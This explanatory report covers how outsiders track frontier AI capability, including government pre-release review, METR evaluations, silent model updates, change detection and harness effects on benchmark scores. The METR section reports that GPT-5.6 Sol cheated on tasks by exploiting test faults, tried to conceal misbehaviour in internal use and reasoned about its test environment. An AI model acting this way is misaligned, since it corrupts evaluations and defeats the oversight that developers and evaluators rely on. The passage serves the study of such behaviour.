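The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. For the 13 days before that, the public had mostly OpenAI's own figures, so a forecaster who updated a capability trend in late June was using scores that OpenAI had selected. The published results were mainly in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI said it would share an expanded set once the models were broadly available.

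### The government's place in the queue

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

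In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Government access can last up to 30 days. O'Brien describes this as a period before public release, but the order places it before release to "other trusted partners", so the public gets access third. If the government took all 30 days and the partner stage then lasted 13 days, as GPT-5.6's did, public testing would begin 43 days after the government's. Four of the six intervals between OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 were 56 days or less, so a 43-day delay could take up most of a model's time as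 the newest version.

The agencies had not finished the framework when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. Quartz judged that the release went beyond the voluntary scheme because the government ended up controlling the access list. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement two weeks after a government order had taken a competitor's model off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence of what developers would volunteer under less pressure.

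OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company without any law or oversight.

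Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but it argued that the June directive did not meet that standard. When the controls ended, it promised government testers computing capacity, technical staff and expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic also records an agreement to collaborate on future releases.

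Public trackers gain little from this, because the government's measurements are classified. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything. The order also defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so a model with large gains in mathematics or office work would not necessarily qualify.

The framework is also secret. The White House finalised it by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and right called for its release. The only companies that had read it were large ones, and the government had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

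The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the terms, a tracker cannot predict how long a particular review might take.

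The US government has also affected other governments' access. The UK AI Security Institute's access depended on agreements that a third party could interrupt. The Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports in September that it would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the Institute before release, but had reversed the request by 11 October.

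### METR's measurement of Mythos Preview

METR is one of the few trackers to have published a result for a model that the public could not use. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model. On 8 May, METR added the result to its running list of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimated time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

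METR wrote "at least" because its tasks could no longer measure the model properly. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, then finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point. Alongside the May announcement, METR warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

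Even the lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is about three times METR's original estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had tested four months earlier. The measurement is therefore good evidence of a large advance, but not of its exact size. METR also tested an early version of the model, and the one that Glasswing partners used may have been better.

METR's evaluation process typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than Fable 5 was on sale before its suspension. METR first sets up access and learns how the model behaves, then chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair. People then check suspicious runs before METR calculates the result.

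Testing a model before launch also lets evaluators publish results sooner. METR had tested GPT-5 by agreement, and its entry for the model is dated within a day of release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and METR added it 55 days later, on 4 February 2026, one day before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. METR added GPT-5.4 after 36 days. Results that appear this late may describe a model that has already been replaced.

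METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations used to judge risks from AI acting autonomously. When METR added Mythos Preview, which few people could use, the list had no entry for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, although both were on general sale. Gaps in a chart drawn from the list are therefore not evidence that progress paused.

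### What deeper access bought in the GPT-5.6 evaluation

OpenAI gave METR much more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer gets. METR could run the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, and it could read the model's raw reasoning, the unedited text generated before an answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about risk.

Each of these kinds of access removes a common doubt about outside tests. Because METR had the final checkpoint, it did not have to guess how much an early version differed from the product, as it had to with GPT-4.5. Refusals could not lower the score of a version without safeguards. Raw reasoning helps a tester judge whether a model solved a task honestly, which turned out to matter most.

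GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
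| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

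The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to METR's recent figures, the frontier time horizon doubles roughly every 4.3 months, so a 24-fold difference corresponds to more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below the early version of Mythos Preview on the standard method but far above it on either of the others. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

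This difficulty came from the model's behaviour and METR's tasks, so more access to the model would not have resolved it. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tracker with only public access would have faced the same problem, probably with less evidence about which attempts involved cheating.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using OpenAI's scores is a weak point, since one purpose of an outside evaluation is to avoid relying on the developer's own results.

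The access helped most in assessing OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, because the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies. It attributed this partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions.

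That reassurance may not carry over to later models. A future model that shows fewer problems may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about its test environment. METR concluded that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish the two explanations, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

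In exchange for access, METR accepted a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's right to approve the report before publication, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considers such reviews reasonable because developers will share technical details more readily if they can check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal them. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it again reported that the review had not changed its conclusions.

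The formal terms gave METR less freedom to publish than the understanding did. METR can freely publish any part that relies only on information that is now public, but OpenAI again had the right to block conclusions based on anything else. Such a clause covers material like the incident reports, which were the most valuable thing METR received. METR supports this form of testing as a step forward but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

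## Establishing exactly which version was tested

METR could be fairly sure that it was testing the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI supplied that checkpoint for testing. A tracker who buys API access has less evidence of which version it is testing. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the provider supplies that name and outsiders cannot check it. If the provider changes the system behind the name, scores from before and after the change belong to different systems, and a chart that joins them can show unexplained progress or decline.

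### Fixing and recording the version

Trackers can avoid much of this confusion through the way they run their tests:

1. Call a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of an alias, such as gpt-5.
2. Record the identifier, the date, the provider and all settings, including the effort level and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word.
3. Keep every request and every raw answer. If the provider later withdraws the model, these are the only direct evidence of how it behaved.
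4. Run a small, fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test, and again before comparing the results with later ones.

Epoch AI follows the second step closely in its public table of models. The entry "o3-2025-04-16_high" gives the model, the snapshot date and the effort level. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has one entry under its plain name and a second for the copy hosted by another company, Fireworks.

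*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) illustrates the last two steps. The study tested twelve models as essay graders and stored all 110,571 requests and answers word for word. Each model also graded the same twelve essays at three points during the study. This check was mainly meant to detect a model that still answered but had started grading differently. It also caught an easier case, when the host stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 partway through and the model no longer answered.

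### What providers let outsiders confirm

These precautions help only if a snapshot stays the same, and trackers mostly have to take the provider's word for that. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can confirm. In a silent update, the provider may change the model's weights, or only the system prompt, a safety classifier, the router or the amount of computation allowed per answer, and can do any of this without changing the model's name.

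Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

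| What an outsider could find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can fix | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
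| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies publish substantial safety results but do not link them to the system customers use. Anthropic came closest to doing so. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has documented identifiers that stay fixed even though they contain no date, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures in that card are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Even with a named snapshot, a customer cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API match those in the evaluation.

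Abraham and Bucknall also assessed seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI, against four criteria. Six met three of them, and Fireworks met two. A tracker cannot assume that a host and the developer serve the same product. For instance, Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on the two services.

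The model host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. An evaluator can record the hash and later request exactly that version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to serve the version that matches the hash, but the example shows that companies could tie names to specific versions much more strictly than most do.

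The scorecard has weaknesses. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody scored the companies a second time independently. The paper also has a small inconsistency. It puts the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions at four in the text but three in the score beside it. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

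The total is also less informative than the individual answers. Three questions about notice periods and how long models stay available can earn up to three points each, while naming the evaluated snapshot earns one. Cohere has the highest percentage score because the chatbot questions did not apply to it and were excluded from its available points, yet it explicitly restricts benchmarking. A low score means that a company published little that outsiders could verify, but it is not evidence that the company changed its models in secret.

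### Two names that do not identify a version

DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' software would continue to work, the usual reason for an alias, and most customers benefit from getting the newer model without changing anything. But a tracker who sees that deepseek-chat scored 60% can't tell which version was tested unless the score has a date.

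In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 models and pointed the model names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner at V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). It planned to retire both names on 24 July. Epoch's table lists DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, under the identifier deepseek-reasoner. Anyone who used that identifier to repeat Epoch's test in May would have tested V4-Flash instead. Epoch's entry also gives the model's proper name and release date, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake.

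The newer names can also come to refer to different versions. DeepSeek later replaced the preview of V4-Flash in its API with V4-Flash-0731, which had the same architecture and size but new post-training. It did not change the models in its app and website at that point, so a tracker could not assume that results from the API applied to the app or website. When DeepSeek launched the full version of V4-Pro in August, it told API customers that "Model names remain unchanged". By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was using the even more general name deepseek-flash. DeepSeek announced these changes, so a tracker who recorded the date of a test can work out from the announcements which model was tested.

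OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants, which it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but neither name matches a dated snapshot. The API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and a reasonable guess is that this is the reasoning model the card calls gpt-5-thinking. But the card does not confirm this, and developers may still be changing checkpoints shortly before launch, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fast model, gpt-5-main, is harder to match because its API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, was an alias.

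The uncertainty about GPT-5 probably matters little for a broad capability trend, since two checkpoints from the same week are likely to score similarly on most tests. It matters more for safety results, because a late change to a classifier or to refusal training can alter them a great deal while barely changing mathematics and coding scores.

### Restrictions on benchmarking

A provider's terms of service may also restrict trackers who want to check its figures. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly bars use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their models to build competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

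The figure of six therefore depends on a strict reading of five contracts. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others regularly publish scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so these companies evidently tolerate independent testing. The paper's one example of enforcement involves a competitor. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The clauses still give a provider grounds to withdraw access from a tracker whose results it dislikes. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing in the public interest, and they also want rules on when providers must disclose changes.

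### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. Michaelov and colleagues note that accuracy differed by as much as 60% between versions. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed. They found that behaviour had changed on certain prompts but saw no evidence of lost capability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) recounts their main objection, which was that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Neither version of GPT-4 seemed to be working out the answer. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the March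 version scored far higher. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that a model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt. It adds that models gain their capabilities in pretraining, which developers do not repeat for an update. The second argument is weaker now that so much improvement comes from post-training, which DeepSeek redid for V4-Flash.

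Epoch's index gives the March snapshot of GPT-4 a score of 126.0 and the June snapshot 121.8, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the scores don't settle whether its ability changed. The two snapshots had different dated names, so the 2023 study compared known versions and did not uncover a secret change. Its lasting lesson for trackers is that if every question in a fixed set of prompts has the same correct answer, a change in which answer the model tends to give looks like a change in its ability.

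### Detecting a change from outside

Monitoring a model by rerunning a whole benchmark every day is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day at a cost of $5 a day, stopped after 40 days. Trackers also can't rely on comparing answers word for word, because an unchanged model often gives different ones. Answers vary partly because the temperature setting deliberately adds randomness, and partly because a provider's hardware processes many customers' requests together, and the mix slightly alters the calculations. A change detector therefore has to test whether two sets of answers differ by more than the usual variation.

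Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by asking for only one token at a time. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for several candidate tokens along with the one it chose. The method sends the single letter "x" repeatedly, records the logarithms of those probabilities, and averages them for each candidate token in an earlier period and a later one. It then calculates the average difference:

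$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate tokens, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the researchers mix the samples from both periods, split them at random many times and recalculate $S$ for each split. If random splits rarely produce an $S$ as large as the original, the system has probably changed.

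The new method was tested on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. It scored 0.915 at telling altered copies from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that its dated snapshots stay fixed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in about 11 years of combined tracking time. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open-weight models, had 34 in about 32 years, roughly four times the rate.

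The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the provider, outsiders cannot tell whether it replaced a model or updated its graphics software. The method also works only where an API returns probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

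Many of the same researchers later removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026). They look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two options for the first token of its response. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives its top choice every time, but if two choices are tied, tiny variations in the calculation decide between them and both appear in repeated tests. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one appears.

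To find such prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They send up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times, so this result on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand.

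In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its change log. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to a newer 14-billion-parameter model. A tracker who kept using the old name would have recorded the newer model's better results as a sudden improvement in the old one.

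This method requires access to the first token the model produces, so it fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does with its strongest models. The researchers also chose endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens. GPT-5's average launch price was about eleven times that limit. Evidence about silent updates therefore comes mostly from cheap and open models, and there is much less of it for the frontier models that trackers care about most.

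### Checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises

A test that detects changes in a model cannot show that the provider was serving the right model at the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. To check for these, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model, so in practice the tests only work for open-weight models.

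*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that sends each prompt to the API once and ranks the answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The prompts look like ordinary requests, so a provider would find it hard to detect the test and switch to the genuine model to answer it.

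Honest providers run the same weights in different ways, which makes substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) treats a range of legitimate set-ups as honest and looks for individual answers that would be unusual under any of them. Its evaluation covered 143,955 answers from 26 honest endpoints and seven that served substitutes. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Rival tests that allowed for the same range of set-ups could not detect a provider that used a substitute for 10% of requests.

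Such partial substitution would be hard to spot but would have a limited effect on a benchmark. If the substitute scored 20 points lower than the real model and answered a tenth of the questions, the overall score would fall by two points, which is enough to change the order of two close models but not to distort a trend over a year.

### How much a new version can change the results

The essay-grading audit shows what can happen when an alias moves to a new version. Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese-language essays on a 0–1,000 scale. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average grade changed between versions in every pair.

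| Older version | Newer version | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' grades drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. Sonnet 4.6 graded much more harshly, though the two versions ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations to human grades of 0.51 and 0.53. Trackers who use one model to grade another's answers face the same risk, so they also need to keep the grader's version fixed.

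Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would change how harshly the models graded but not a standard measure of their agreement with human graders. Agreement did change, however, in four of the five pairs. Regrading 20 essays under both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, while the smallest, in Opus, needed about 100. Trackers can use these numbers as a rough guide to the size of a fixed prompt set.

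All five comparisons were between openly different versions on one hosting platform, so they support fixing the version tested but don't show whether a fixed version changes over time. Harshness is also more a matter of behaviour than capability, and scores on a test with definite right answers might shift less.

Users often say that a model has "got dumber", which people tend to take as a sign that the provider changed it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested another explanation using votes from Arena. Of the 129 models they classified, 33 were dated snapshots, 73 had fixed open weights and 23 were aliases. Excluding the aliases left 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which neither model should have changed.

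The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, whereas it should have changed if one model in a pair had deteriorated. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 started out harsher than newcomers in 2023.

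The result assumes that the snapshots stayed fixed, which the researchers could not verify directly. They looked for indirect signs of change, such as shifts in answer length, and still found a rise of 1.16 points a month among models whose answer length was stable. They also found a rise of 2.12 points among pairs of open-weight models. Harder questions could explain part of the trend, although it persisted on easy English prompts. On balance, the study is strong evidence that users' standards rose, and a good reason not to treat complaints alone as proof of a silent update. It does not rule out updates in particular products, especially the aliases the researchers excluded.

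### Open weights as a fixed reference

Once a tracker has downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot change or withdraw that copy. But developers sometimes replace the published file, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note when and where they obtained it and to keep their own copy if they can. They also recommend recording the hardware and software, which can affect the model's answers even when the weights are identical.

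Trackers who use a hosting company instead, to avoid the cost of hardware, are less certain which version they tested. Hosts often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs faster and more cheaply. This can change its behaviour. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the precision for each model. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision. A tracker should therefore record the host as part of the version and, where possible, compare some of the host's answers with those from a local copy.

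Open models also lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

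The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which places it between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Epoch had earlier found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It thinks the true gap may be wider than its estimates, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models sometimes don't release their strongest ones.

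## Choosing effort levels and test software, and checking whether a score describes the released model

A tracker can get very different scores from the same model snapshot. GPT-5.6 Sol was run with the same weights in three setups on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports scores of 13.3% with the benchmark's official harness and 38.3% with two of OpenAI's own settings switched on. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports 95.35% in a harness that outside researchers built.

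### Why one name covers a range of capability

Much of the range comes from effort levels. GPT-6 Astra has six, from "none" to "max". Some companies also sell a "pro" version, or a multi-agent mode that runs several copies of a model at once and combines their work. In July 2025, for example, xAI reported 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for Grok 4 without tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, its multi-agent version, with tools. Those two figures don't isolate the effect of the extra agents, because tool use also differed.

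The harness can matter more than any of these settings. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against the moves so far, and plan inside it. They first had GPT-5.6 Sol play every game at the "xhigh" level, then used "max" to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score.

Developers improve their own harnesses too, often on the day they release a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the Codex harness and advertised that tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, finished 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure reflects both the new model and the new harness. It fairly describes the product, because customers got both, but a tracker cannot use it to measure how much the model itself improved.

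### What to hold constant

A tracker who compares models has to decide which conditions to equalize, and each choice produces a different kind of estimate.

| Choice | What the score estimates | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | What most customers get | Developers pick different defaults and can change them |
| Highest setting | The most the model can do on sale | It may cost far more than customers would pay |
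| Equal cost | What a given budget buys | Prices change, and developers set them for commercial reasons |
| Same harness for all | The difference between models under one set of rules | The rules may suit some models better than others |
| Each developer's harness | What each company's full system can do | Model and software improve together |

For tracking frontier capabilities over time, the highest effort setting usually makes the most sense, and Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across settings. A business deciding which model to buy needs to compare models at equal cost. Safety evaluators have reason to spend heavily and try several harnesses, since someone with enough money who wanted to misuse the model could do the same.

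### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, which the ARC Prize Foundation set at the median for people who completed that level. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

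The two harnesses grew out of a dispute in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for official tests. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarize old messages, which OpenAI calls compaction. When OpenAI ran the public games with both settings, the model's score nearly tripled and it produced about a sixth as much output.

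OpenAI concluded that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide what to write in its notes. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness is meant to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed, including reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

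*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the November figures. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is evidently a Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
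| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the Provider Adapter is the better guide for someone building software on OpenAI's API, who can switch on the same features. Its 70.3% with the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, or with earlier models that ARC Prize tested only in that harness. The Standard score also still has room to rise. It increased by 7.6 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the Provider Adapter score was already near 100%.

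But a shared harness affects some models more than others. Gemini 4 Argon lost nearly three times as many points as Fable 5.2 when it ran without its developer's features. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model performs with an unfamiliar way of handling memory. That is a real ability, but probably not what most readers think a reasoning score measures.

Mixing the two harnesses in one series is a clearer mistake. ARC Prize's results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, in which GPT-5.6 has 7.78% and GPT-6, less than two months later, has 99.95%, an apparent gain of 92 points. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, so about two-fifths of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

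The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, while OpenAI's announcement led with 99.9%. The criticism of OpenAI's presentation is fair, but the headline overstates the harness's role, because a 55-point gain in an unchanged harness is a very large improvement in the model.

### How effort and budget change the result

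ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at all six effort levels in both harnesses. The dollar figures are the cost of a whole run at public API prices.

| Effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
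| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels in the Standard harness, but by about three in the Provider Adapter, so a tracker who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters. The model did far better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

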